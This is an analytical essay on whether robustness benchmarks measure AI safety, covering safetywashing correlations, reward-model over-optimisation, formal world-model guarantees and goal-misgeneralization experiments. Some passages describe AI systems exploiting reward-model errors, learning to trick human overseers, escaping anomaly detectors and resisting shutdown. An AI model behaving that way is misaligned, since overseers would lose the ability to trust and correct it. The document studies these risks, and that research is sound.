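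It is also doubtful that the part of a robustness score not explained by ordinary accuracy measures a single property. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven shifted test sets. They removed the part of each result that ordinary accuracy predicted and correlated the remainders. For some pairs of test sets, the correlation was positive in one model and negative in another, with no clear pattern by model size or training data. One model scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The experiments cover a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, but they suggest that success on one shifted test should not be treated as general robustness.

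### From a test for methods to a test for benchmarks

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the same concern into a rule for safety research. They ask researchers with a new method to measure how much it improves both a safety metric and general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet. A method clearly helps if it improves only the safety metric. If it also improves general capabilities, it has what they call a capabilities externality, and its effect on overall safety is unclear because greater capability can help or harm safety. The goal is differential safety progress, which means improving a safety property more than general capability gains would have. Effective robustness is a special case of this comparison, with accuracy under distribution shift as the safety metric and ordinary accuracy as the capability.

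Their example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs. More accurate ImageNet models are generally better at it, but some methods improve detection without making the model much more accurate. Those methods make differential progress even though the benchmark is correlated with capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They began with a table $B$ of the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After standardising each column, they found the first principal component $\text{PC}_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Model $i$ then gets the capability score

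$$s_i = (B \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

The capabilities correlation of a safety benchmark is the rank correlation across models between the capability score $s_i$ and the benchmark's scores. A correlation of 100% means the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as general capability, and −100% means it reverses that order. Ren and colleagues flip scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. Two capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything under 40% low. For image classifiers, the capability score is ImageNet accuracy.

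### Old photographs and new attacks

The results for robustness go in opposite directions. In the table, the two calibration rows give correlations with accuracy on ImageNet.

| Benchmark or metric | What a good score requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying photographs that fooled an older network | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based attack on ImageNet | Classifying photographs that an attacker has altered to fool the network | −41.8% |
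| ANLI | Answering questions about sentences that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | The same | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | The same | −28.4% |
| Brier score | Being accurate and having well-judged confidence | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Having well-judged confidence | 15.2% |

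ImageNet-A and ANLI were adversarial only against the models that existed when researchers built them. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50, which they say was used to filter ImageNet-A, score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Safety researchers can hardly raise ImageNet-A scores faster than general progress on ImageNet does. The theory behind accuracy on the line suggests why gradient-based attacks are different, since an attacker who sees the network can choose the most damaging change to the input.

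The 97.9% and −41.8% figures are hard to compare directly because Ren and colleagues measured the first on 63 standard models and the second on 64 models that had nearly all been through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand attacks. Of those 64, 52 are versions of four networks trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually reduces ordinary accuracy, so the negative figure probably reflects that trade-off more than what happens as standard models improve. The broader point likely still holds, because Miller and colleagues note that ordinary training gives little or no protection against such attacks, however accurate the model. The 97.9% is also a narrower result than a correlation with capability across 12 different benchmarks. ImageNet and ImageNet-A use the same kind of label, so the figure shows that a model's rank on one photograph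 test predicts its rank on another.

The jailbreaks need another explanation, because Ren and colleagues used prompts prepared in advance and did not tailor them to each model. The failure itself may be different. A jailbroken chatbot may answer the forbidden question very well, and greater capability gives it no obvious reason to refuse. This fits Mikulik's two axes fairly well, although resisting a hostile user is not the same as keeping a goal under distribution shift. Sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, also got worse as the chat models became more capable.

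The calibration result shows that the choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. The Brier score, in the form that looks only at confidence in the chosen answer, is the sum of a calibration term and a term that depends largely on accuracy. If a model always has the same confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, its score is

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. One that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time scores about 0.098, so it looks much better even though it is overconfident by nine points and the first model's confidence is perfect. RMS calibration error keeps only the square root of the calibration term, and nearly all of the correlation with accuracy disappears.

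A robustness benchmark could make a similar correction by reporting effective robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich did something close to this in 2019 when they subtracted each network's clean error from its error on ImageNet-C. Ren and colleagues say that later work moved away from such controls, and they doubt that researchers will keep following norms about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular. They prefer metrics that control for capability by design.

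These findings are awkward for defenders of robustness benchmarks, and two of ImageNet-A's creators helped produce them. Steven Basart co-led the technical work, and Dan Hendrycks had the idea for the study and made all the major decisions about its framing. But Hendrycks had not accepted the critics' view. The study lists the distinction between misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization among several "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research, and it reports that two popular tests of alignment with human preferences have capabilities correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%. Those correlations are a fair criticism of the tests, but they are not evidence that capable systems keep their goals when the distribution shifts, because the tests measure whether people like a chatbot's answers and were not designed to reveal a hidden wrong goal.

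### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Critch's commercial argument gives a reason to expect the trend to continue: companies can't sell products that fail outside the laboratory, so they will pay for robustness themselves. Taori and colleagues, who are not arguing against robustness research, likewise describe it as a key problem holding back deployment. *Safetywashing* gives a version about self-driving cars, in which poor robustness is what keeps them off the roads and improving it simply makes them more capable. (The study lists this among the dubious arguments too.)

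The reply is that markets underprovide protection from rare events. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a problem is more likely to be neglected if solving it mainly helps with rare but very damaging events, or with harms spread among people outside the transaction. They add that competition can lead teams to cut corners on safety. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $5 million a year would save society an expected $45 million a year after its cost, but leave the shareholders an expected $4.5 million a year worse off.

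The reply is sound, but it mostly applies to less popular benchmarks, because ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and WILDS contain almost no rare disasters like those in the example.

Commercial pressure can also fail to fix common problems if buyers can't see them. A hospital comparing X-ray models by average accuracy could well choose the one that does worse on patients with pleural conditions. Many health organisations also kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. Even a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success, as Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes show. Critch's argument is therefore most convincing for failures that are frequent, visible and costly to the seller.

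### An irrelevant score or a poor target

A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if it correlates highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues themselves say that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. If a robustness score did predict accidents, it would still predict them however closely it followed general capability. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how well the models perform. If every model's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by half, their order and the 97.9% correlation would stay the same, but the drop would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to install one of them.

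The figures better support the conclusion that such a score is a poor target for safety research. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers move to problems that will persist as models grow, because larger models will probably improve on the others anyway. This seems right for ImageNet-A, where accuracy has risen steeply with ordinary accuracy. A team that raises it by building a generally better classifier has made no differential progress. The same approach could even do harm if it makes an agent with a wrong goal more capable, which is the worry behind the backfire claim.

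The conclusion doesn't extend to all robustness research. A correlation across existing models reflects what past methods achieved, but a new method can still beat the trend, as some did on ImageNet-R. The language models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues recommend checking them regularly for this reason.

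A low correlation is not enough to answer the critics either. Accuracy under gradient-based attack easily passes the correlation test, yet the measurement claim applies to it as much as to ImageNet-A. Robustness researchers can still use the test to find failures that ordinary progress leaves unchanged or makes worse. On the 55,000 chest X-rays, for example, a developer who simply builds a model with higher ordinary accuracy should expect it to do worse.

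## The argument that alignment guarantees require capability robustness

Safe systems may need to stay competent under distribution shift, even if benchmark scores for that competence are a poor target for safety researchers. The prerequisite reply is based on this need. Hendrycks made the reply to alignment researchers in only a few sentences, so its premises need spelling out.

### A one-way implication

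The usual starting point is Hubinger's decomposition of alignment. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, he draws a diagram in which each arrow is an implication, so that solving the smaller problems solves the larger one. One of the arrows is

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective, the one it appears to be optimising, would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it performs well on that objective outside the training distribution.

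Capability robustness is not sufficient for alignment, because an agent can satisfy the definition while performing well on a harmful objective. Whether it is necessary is less clear. Hubinger warns that his implications do not necessarily hold in reverse, and this one does not, since an agent too inept to affect anything is impact aligned but not capability robust. A reader of Hubinger's post gave the example of a weak robot that only wants to beat someone at chess. It may be harmless because it concentrates on making good moves, while a stronger robot might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. The weak robot is safe because it is incompetent, and not because it is intent aligned in Hubinger's sense, since the best policy for its objective includes the drug.

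The prerequisite reply therefore needs more than Hubinger's diagram. One valid version runs as follows:

1. The guarantee covers conditions that differ from those in training.
2. In some of those conditions, an incompetent action would cause harm that the guarantee rules out.
3. Nothing else, such as a monitor, a cautious fallback or a person, would prevent the harm.
4. So the guarantee holds only if the system stays competent in those conditions.

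The premise that conditions will differ is hard to deny. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. Incompetence would do serious harm in some jobs, such as driving a car, but not in others, such as checking spelling. The premise that nothing else would prevent the harm is the easiest to attack, since engineers install fallbacks for that purpose.

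Another reader of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* suggested defining competence more broadly. No agent can do well in every environment, so a capability-robust agent presumably has to keep learning while in use, or notice unfamiliar conditions and fail gracefully. If failing gracefully counts as performing well, the case that alignment guarantees require capability robustness becomes stronger, because the agent's caution is then part of its competence. But the term then covers much more than the benchmarks measure. A self-driving car that pulls over in thick fog would be capability robust, but ImageNet-C gives a classifier no credit for declining to label a foggy photograph.

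The same reader doubted that Hubinger's two conditions are enough even together. A well-meaning AI researcher could unwittingly build a dangerous system, and it is hard to say what capability robustness that researcher lacks. One could answer that a fully competent person would have noticed the danger. This preserves the claim that the two conditions are enough, but it makes capability robustness so demanding that no practical test could certify it.

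### When more competence lowers the expected loss

Improving something that a full guarantee requires can still do harm if the rest is not yet in place. A small calculation shows when this happens. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Let $c$ be the chance that a system's competence holds under shift and $g$ the chance that its goal holds, and treat the two as independent. Incompetence costs $A$, whatever the goal. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal costs $B$, and competent pursuit of the right goal costs nothing. The expected loss is

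$$L = (1-c)A + c(1-g)B$$

and its rate of change as competence improves is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (1-g)B - A$$

Raising $c$ lowers the expected loss only if $(1-g)B < A$, which is the same as $g > 1 - A/B$. If a wrong goal causes five times as much loss as incompetence, $g$ has to be above 0.8. If it causes a hundred times as much, $g$ has to be above 0.99.

| $B$ | $g$ | Expected loss at $c = 0.5$ | Expected loss at $c = 0.9$ |
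|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Defenders who recommend making systems more capability robust in general assume a high $g$ or a modest $B$, while critics who make the backfire claim assume the opposite. Both can be right about the systems they have in mind. For a tumour classifier, relying on a wrong cue is about as bad as any other mistake, so $B$ is close to $A$ and more competence helps at almost any $g$. For an agent that could resist shutdown, $B$ might be a million times $A$, and $g$ would have to exceed 0.999999 for more competence to help. Mikulik's warning in *2-D Robustness* about robust capabilities without a robust goal fits the agent much better than the classifier. The calculation can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has a good estimate of $g$ for advanced systems, and $B$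 depends on what those systems will be able to do.

Raising $g$, by contrast, always lowers the expected loss, at a rate of $cB$. If $B$ is 5 and $c$ and $g$ are both 0.9, one extra percentage point of $g$ lowers the loss nine times as much as one extra point of $c$. This favours work on goals unless gaining a point of $g$ takes more than nine times the resources of gaining a point of $c$, which it might. Researchers have many ways to raise and measure competence under shift, but far fewer for goals.

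The calculation assumes that $c$ can change while $g$ and $B$ stay fixed, though a method that improves competence may also make the goal more robust, as more varied levels did in CoinRun. With $B$ at 100 and $g$ at 0.9, more competence alone is harmful, but raising $c$ from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes worthwhile if $g$ also rises slightly, to above 0.915. Greater competence can also increase $B$, as it did for the chess robot, which makes the condition harder to meet.

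The formula also leaves out the benefits of a system that works. If competent pursuit of the right goal is worth 1, the thresholds for $g$ fall from 0.8 to about 0.67 and from 0.99 to about 0.98. A fallback that halves the cost of incompetence but does nothing about wrong goals raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 when $B$ is 5, because there is less to gain by preventing blunders. If the fallback halves both costs, the threshold doesn't change.

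Finally, the formula treats competence as all or nothing, but a system may lose one ability and keep another. For instance, the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe could become bad at judging outcomes but stay good at bringing them about.

### Reward models under optimisation pressure

That possibility leads to a stronger version of the prerequisite reply, about the components that represent or check a system's goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 analysis from FAR.AI, distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. A reward model is a helper that learns to predict how people would rate the main system's outputs. Developers then train the main system to get high predicted ratings. Other helpers assist human overseers or look for suspicious behaviour.

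Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a reward model has to withstand adversarial pressure as well as ordinary distribution shift, because a system that maximises a learned objective has an incentive to find and exploit the errors in it, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier. They recommend making learned reward functions robust to attack and regularly testing them for loopholes. Writing for alignment researchers in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks gave this incentive as the reason adversarial robustness matters for existential risk.

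The mechanism is easy to write down. Let $u$ be the true value of an output and $\hat r$ the reward model's score, so that

$$\hat r = u + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. The error may average zero over the examples that people rated, but training pushes the main system towards outputs where it is large and positive. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out, the optimised system produces a new distribution of outputs, and good predictions on the old distribution guarantee nothing on the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives. In the medical cases, the shift came from a new hospital. Here, the training process creates it.

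Suppose all of a system's candidate answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the system picks an answer at random, the average error is zero. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the reward model overrates that answer by about 2.5 on average, and with 10,000 answers by about 3.9. The reward model's average accuracy over all the answers is the same in each case. In an extreme real case, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a legal reasoning model raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to +1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero.

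How much pressure a helper faces depends on its job. The FAR.AI researchers rated several approaches, and they call the ratings subjective:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human overseers | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
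| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A system that learns by imitation needs only to match its examples, so it gains little from fooling anyone. An auditing tool supplies no training signal, but if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes the audit, they indirectly select for systems that pass.

In the expected-loss calculation, a more robust reward model raises $g$, and a more robust overseer may reduce $B$ by catching a wrong goal early. Either change lowers the expected loss at any level of competence. The backfire claim therefore has little force against this kind of robustness work if the methods don't also make the main system more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats the main system's robustness as a lesser concern, on the grounds that an aligned but exploitable system would not necessarily be dangerous and might be able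 to repair itself. Hubinger's version differs considerably because it requires the agent itself to stay competent.

Helpers can also have the wrong target. A reward model that perfectly predicts human approval in every condition will still reward a system for deceiving the humans. Robustness preserves whatever standard the helper has learned, so the measurement claim applies to helpers as well as agents.

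Reward models may also need less robustness than this argument suggests. A reward model only has to be right about the outputs the main system currently produces. Developers can collect fresh human ratings as the system changes, so that people correct each error the system exploits. Poor robustness would then mean paying for more ratings, not losing control of the goal. The FAR.AI researchers agree that online feedback helps, but they think the main system may exploit errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick the people. I think the dispute about speed is hard to settle without measurements, and the answer probably differs between training runs.

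A more robust reward model would at least give people more time to make corrections, but it would not stop a system from tricking them.

Researchers may also fail to make helpers robust. The FAR.AI researchers put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, only afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%. Part of their evidence comes from Go, where they trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman program. The adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. A system can evidently be excellent on average and still have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can find. They therefore prefer "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even with vulnerable helpers. If such methods succeed, the premise that nothing else would prevent the harm is false, so the prerequisite reply fails for those systems.

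### Whether corrupted photographs test the helpers

Image-corruption benchmarks test very little of this. ImageNet-C averages errors over a fixed set of corruptions and doesn't search for the ones that would hurt a particular classifier most. This is like checking a reward model on randomly chosen answers, when the danger comes from the answer it scores highest out of thousands. An average barely reflects an error on that one answer. A closer test would be to train a system against the reward model and have people judge the results.

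Benchmarks of deliberate attacks are closer to what this argument requires, because the attacker searches for errors. But many of them allow only tiny changes to an image, whereas a language model optimised against a reward model can write anything. Hendrycks and colleagues ask researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defenders don't know in advance. They also suggest that systems built to withstand worst-case attacks may cope better with rare natural events. Defenders of ImageNet-C would need to show the reverse, that robustness to fog and blur carries over to inputs chosen by an optimiser. Ren and colleagues found opposite correlations for ImageNet-A and gradient-based attacks, which gives little reason to expect this.

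Anomaly detectors have a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues hope detectors will help spot deceptive models and decide when to stop an agent. But the usual benchmarks take their unfamiliar inputs from fixed datasets that weren't designed to look normal. A system that gains by escaping detection would try to look normal, so a good score on those datasets is weak evidence that the detector would catch it.

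Performance in fog does matter directly in some cases, such as when a helper uses a camera to confirm that a robot's path is clear. Hendrycks and a co-author also argue in their forum post that robustness is easier to achieve in a limited area than across many tasks, and that it matters most in moral decision-making. This would be a reason to build benchmarks for the models that evaluate actions, whether or not robustness on photographs improves.

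### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers want to replace tests with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are not enough, because they assure safety only if a system is used in conditions similar to those it was tested in. A million safe miles is good evidence about a self-driving car until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

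Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally. If the verifier checks every output before it takes effect, the AI can become incompetent without breaking the guarantee, but the world model has to remain accurate, so the need for robustness moves from the AI to the world model.

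Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what an inaccurate world model costs. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the probability of an error at each step is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only about 37% assurance. Getting to 99% requires an error probability of about one in 100,000. In the formula, $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at a step given that none has happened yet. If $\epsilon$ is instead the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed minimum is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero for an error probability of one in a thousand over 1,000 steps.

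Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where human behaviour is too complex to predict, a world model could specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier could check the AI against all of them. For example, a proof about a delivery robot might cover every path a pedestrian could take at up to a given speed, so a change in how people usually walk would not affect it. But the more behaviours the set includes, the fewer useful things the robot can provably do safely.

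Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes the assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. The point about assumptions is fair, but the argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because an AI needs only one working plan to cause a disaster, and ruling out disasters takes a model that is right about every plan the AI might try.

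*Epistemic Traps* (2026) extends the objection by pointing out that a policy can pass verification under a badly specified world model and still be catastrophic in reality. The paper is partly about an agent's own beliefs, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can audit separately. An audit would help only with errors that the auditors notice. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys the field and concludes that high predictive accuracy is not enough either, because errors at any stage from observation to action can lead to unsafe decisions.

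*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this clearly with games. Language models wrote the rules of a game as code, called a world model, which a planner used to look ahead and choose moves. The usual check accepts a world model if it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A world model without this rule could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner considered. Yet a planner using it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules.

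The expected harm from a missing rule is

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N$$

where the play cost is the resulting drop in win rate, rarity is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and $N$ is the number of games in the check. The play cost here was 0.091. With a check of 10 random games, the danger is about 0.07, and with 100 games it falls to about 0.007. If the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, a check of 100 games would leave the danger at about 0.09, almost the full cost.

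Aguilar Martín designed the game to produce this failure, and found no such gap in small games with complete rules. But the result shows why the choice of test conditions matters, because random games, like random corruptions, miss the situations that a capable planner seeks out. In another specially built game, a faulty model passed 8,156 checks without a mismatch and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. Outside games, there may be no trusted planner to provide that example.

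Even with a perfect world model, the specification could be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, got the syntax right 96.1% of the time but the meaning right only 24.8 to 34.2% of the time. A sound verifier given the wrong specification will certify the wrong behaviour. Formal methods therefore have the same two requirements as Hubinger's agent: the model must hold in new conditions, and the specification must express what people want.

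The main public effort to build such guarantees has scaled back where it expects to apply them first. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says the programme dropped a plan to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI progress had been so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. The money went to verification tools instead. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, focuses first on cybersecurity and lists energy grids, transport and medical devices among the later possibilities.

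Software is a sensible starting point because engineers can define much of a program's environment, which makes distribution shift less of a threat to the proof. They have no such control over the environment of a power grid or hospital. For systems like these, Ammann's plan includes monitors that check whether incoming observations still fit the world model and alert people to anomalies that may affect safety. This is close to out-of-distribution detection, but the monitors must detect when the assumptions behind a proof have failed, which a test with unfamiliar photographs does not measure.

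## Experiments on whether robustness tools catch or prevent wrong-goal behaviour

A system that asks for help in unfamiliar conditions might avoid wrong-goal behaviour as well as blunders. Researchers tested this on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, and the results were not encouraging.

### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right and tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. At any time step, the agent could ask a mentor to choose its next move. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. A run scored 10 if the agent got the coin and 0 if it didn't. The team tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking, because the cost of a supervisor's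 time varies widely between applications.

The first five methods monitored how decided the agent was. At each step the agent gives every possible action $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It asked for help if its likeliest action had a low probability, if the action it had picked had a low probability, if the raw network score behind either of these was low, or if the entropy was high:

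$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. The team set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour on training levels, for example at the value that would be crossed only in the 20% of training steps where the agent was least certain.

All five methods got the coin more often than an agent with no help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. One would expect this of a competent agent with a wrong goal, since it is sure what to do until it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end. A threshold set to trigger requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on very close to 20% of steps in use, so moving the coin apparently left the agent about as sure of its actions as before.

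Trinh and colleagues then tried a standard anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, which uses what the agent sees rather than what it plans to do. Deep-SVDD learns to map training observations into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw screen image, and the other used features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The version with network features clearly beat the five action-based methods, while the raw-image version only barely beat them. The coin takes up very few pixels, which may be why its position was hard to detect.

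The most important comparison was with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the five action-based methods and about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin. They found no correlation between the coin's appearance and the requests from the better version of Deep-SVDD. They conclude that asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. This is true, but the improvement came from the mentor, since a mentor who knows the right goal improves the score whenever it takes over, and the detectors did not choose better moments than chance.

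The team also trained two policies directly on the levels with moved coins to decide at each step whether to use the agent's move or the mentor's. This isn't feasible in practice because it requires access to the test conditions, but it shows that the timing of requests for help could be much better. Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that received the screen as input used the mentor's move 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features used the mentor's move more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). This second policy used the mentor's move near ledges, where the coin often lay and where a bad jump would carry the agent over it.

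Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin, because an agent that ignored the coin in training lost nothing. They inferred this from when the policies asked for help and did not search the network for a representation of the coin. If they are right, detectors built on a system's own features have a serious problem, because the process that gave the agent a wrong goal would also have removed the information needed to notice it. The experiment covers only one game, one training method and one anomaly detector, so a better detector that works on raw images might still succeed.

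### Rejecting targets that cannot be reached

Other researchers have tried to stop agents from adopting bad targets. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that plan with a generator, a learned model that proposes situations to aim for. The generator sometimes proposes situations that can't exist, or that exist but that the agent can no longer reach. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports the experiments at greater length.

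The main test was a grid game where an agent must cross a field of lava, collect a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The agent can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, any situation without the sword is unreachable. In one set of runs, the generator proposed impossible situations about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5% of the time. If an agent treats these situations as reachable, it may base its whole plan on them.

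The remedy is a second learned model, an evaluator, which estimates how many steps $D(s,g)$ the agent needs to get from its present state $s$ to a target $g$. After each move to a new state $s'$, training pulls the estimate towards

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

where $D(s',g)$ is 0 if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the game has ended without its doing so. Estimates for unreachable targets therefore keep growing, and the agent rejects those targets. The evaluator also has to learn about targets that no agent has ever reached, or it will make the same mistakes as the agent. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained it partly on the generator's own proposals and partly on situations from other attempts at the same task.

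Zhao trained agents on 50 layouts for 1.5 million moves, repeated each experiment 20 times, and tested the agents on new layouts with more or less lava. With the evaluator, a planning agent called Skipper estimated distances more accurately, chose fewer impossible or unreachable targets, and succeeded more often on the new layouts. A second planner, LEAP, also improved. It commits to a chain of targets, so one bad target ruins the plan, and it failed so often on the full 12-by-12 grid that Zhao switched to a smaller one. In a simpler game where the only bad targets were impossible situations, Skipper did best with the evaluator trained most on the generator's own proposals.

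In the thesis, Zhao argues that better judgement about targets reduces failures of both capability and goal. An agent has to understand its own abilities to judge whether a target is reachable, and an agent that judges well is less likely to favour a bad target. This would support the prerequisite reply, because one robust component would protect both competence and goals. But Zhao also says the work "was not established on this perspective", and the experiments don't separate the two failures. They measure errors in estimated distance, how often the agent chooses a bad target, and how often it succeeds. An agent that dies in the lava and an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing would both count as unsuccessful.

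An impossible target is also different from a wrong goal. The right-hand wall in CoinRun is easy to reach, so an evaluator of this kind would approve it. Zhao's agents earn their reward by defeating the monster, and one that heads for a place that doesn't exist has a mistaken belief about how to reach the monster. Amodei and colleagues would have classed this as a failure of belief, with the objective intact. It counts as a failure of goal only if "goal" covers every intermediate target, as it does in Zhao's argument, and not just what the agent ultimately pursues. To test for a wrong ultimate goal, researchers could always place the monster beside a tree in training and somewhere else in testing, then count how many agents went to the tree with and without the evaluator.

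### Reward models under optimisation

The prerequisite reply is strongest for helper systems such as reward models, whose errors can give a language model the wrong goal during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the set-up that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to produce the early evidence. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller proxy models learned from its ratings. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising but the gold score eventually fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Larger proxies and more training data reduced it but did not remove it.

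According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason why even unlimited ratings may not produce the best language model. If a reward model is too simple to match people's judgements everywhere, the version that best fits the language model's current answers is not the one that best fits its answers after it has changed.

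Researchers have since worked out more precisely when optimisation does harm. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the simplest kind, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at score rank $u$, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The average true quality of the chosen answer is

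$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates at the top of the ranking. At $N = 64$, about half of it lies in the top 1%. Suppose that true quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 with score, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless.

| Answers to choose from | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
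| 200 | 0.13 |

The defect lowers the average quality of all answers by only 0.01, but with 200 answers to choose from it ruins the result.

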